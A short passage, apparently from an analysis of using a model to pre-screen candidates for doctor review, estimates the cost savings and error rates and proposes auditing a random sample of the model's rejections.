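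The doctors carry out about 9,000 reviews instead of 55,000, and the cost falls from $4.15 million to $0.67 million. At two cents per candidate, the model adds about $1,200. If the model's mistakes are independent of the doctors', the number of wrong labels also falls, from 480 to about 60.

They may not be independent, so the developers should spend part of the saving on reviewing a random sample of the model's rejections. Having one doctor review each of 500 rejections would cost $37,500. About three would be real failures, too few to estimate the rate accurately. But no one reviews the rejections anywhere else in the procedure, and the developers could use those three failures to start the next search.
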